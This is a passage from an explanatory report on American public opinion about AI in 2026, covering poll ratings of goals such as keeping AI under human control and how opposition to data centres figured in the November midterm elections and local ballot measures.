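Respondents to the AP-NORC poll also rated how important various goals should be to the government. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. President Trump had rejected a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, so he differed from most of the public on this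 point. But respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up for human control. It also doesn't show how much the issue would influence their vote.

### AI in the November elections

The congressional elections on 3 November tested how much these opinions mattered. In exit polls by CBS News (2026), voters ranked the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Democrats won largely because voters were frustrated with prices and Trump's policies, according to a separate analysis of those polls by CBS News (2026).

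AI became an issue in the campaign mainly because of data centres, the buildings full of computers on which models are trained and run. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. These voters were again asked about the issue directly, and many of them may have decided mostly on the cost of living. Large majorities opposed building a data centre in their own community, and opposition was stronger among voters who thought AI would do more harm than good.

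Whether this opposition changed votes is disputed. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, describes an August poll of 1,000 Americans. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%. Much of that lead arose because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres (76%, against 52% of Republicans). The researchers still found a link between opposition and voting preference after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic differences.

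The link is suggestive, but the August poll recorded people's intentions only once, so it can't show that anyone switched. Trump strongly supported data centres, so dislike of him could have turned some people against both data centres and his party's candidates. CBS found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area and voted Republican anyway. A few switchers would be enough to decide a close race, so data centres may have decided some seats without much effect on the national vote.

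Another exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Hart Research ran the poll for Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in the result. In September, AP-NORC found no similar advantage on AI in general. When it asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

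The results of local ballot measures were clearer. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures in the count that the survey researchers used, although one of these, in Kansas, restricted a type of battery storage. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Residents probably organised votes in places where many of them were angry. But national polls suggest that opposition wasn't limited to those places, since 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community in both Quinnipiac's March poll and the August one.

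In August, the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. The most common reason was environmental damage (28%), while 15% cited noise and other effects on quality of life and 10% cited higher utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them wanted developers to prove AI safe before using it on a massive scale. Of these answers, that one came closest to the concerns of the people who signed the statement on extinction.

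There is no comparable evidence that fear of extinction changed votes. The effect of fear for jobs is harder to assess. Candidates campaigned on it and voters were unhappy about the economy, but someone who voted over the cost of living wasn't necessarily thinking about AI. The August researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to regulate AI. That incentive looks strongest for rules on electricity bills and on where companies can build data centres. Few voters would object to safety tests for advanced models, but a politician would probably lose fewer votes by neglecting those tests than by letting a data centre raise electricity prices.
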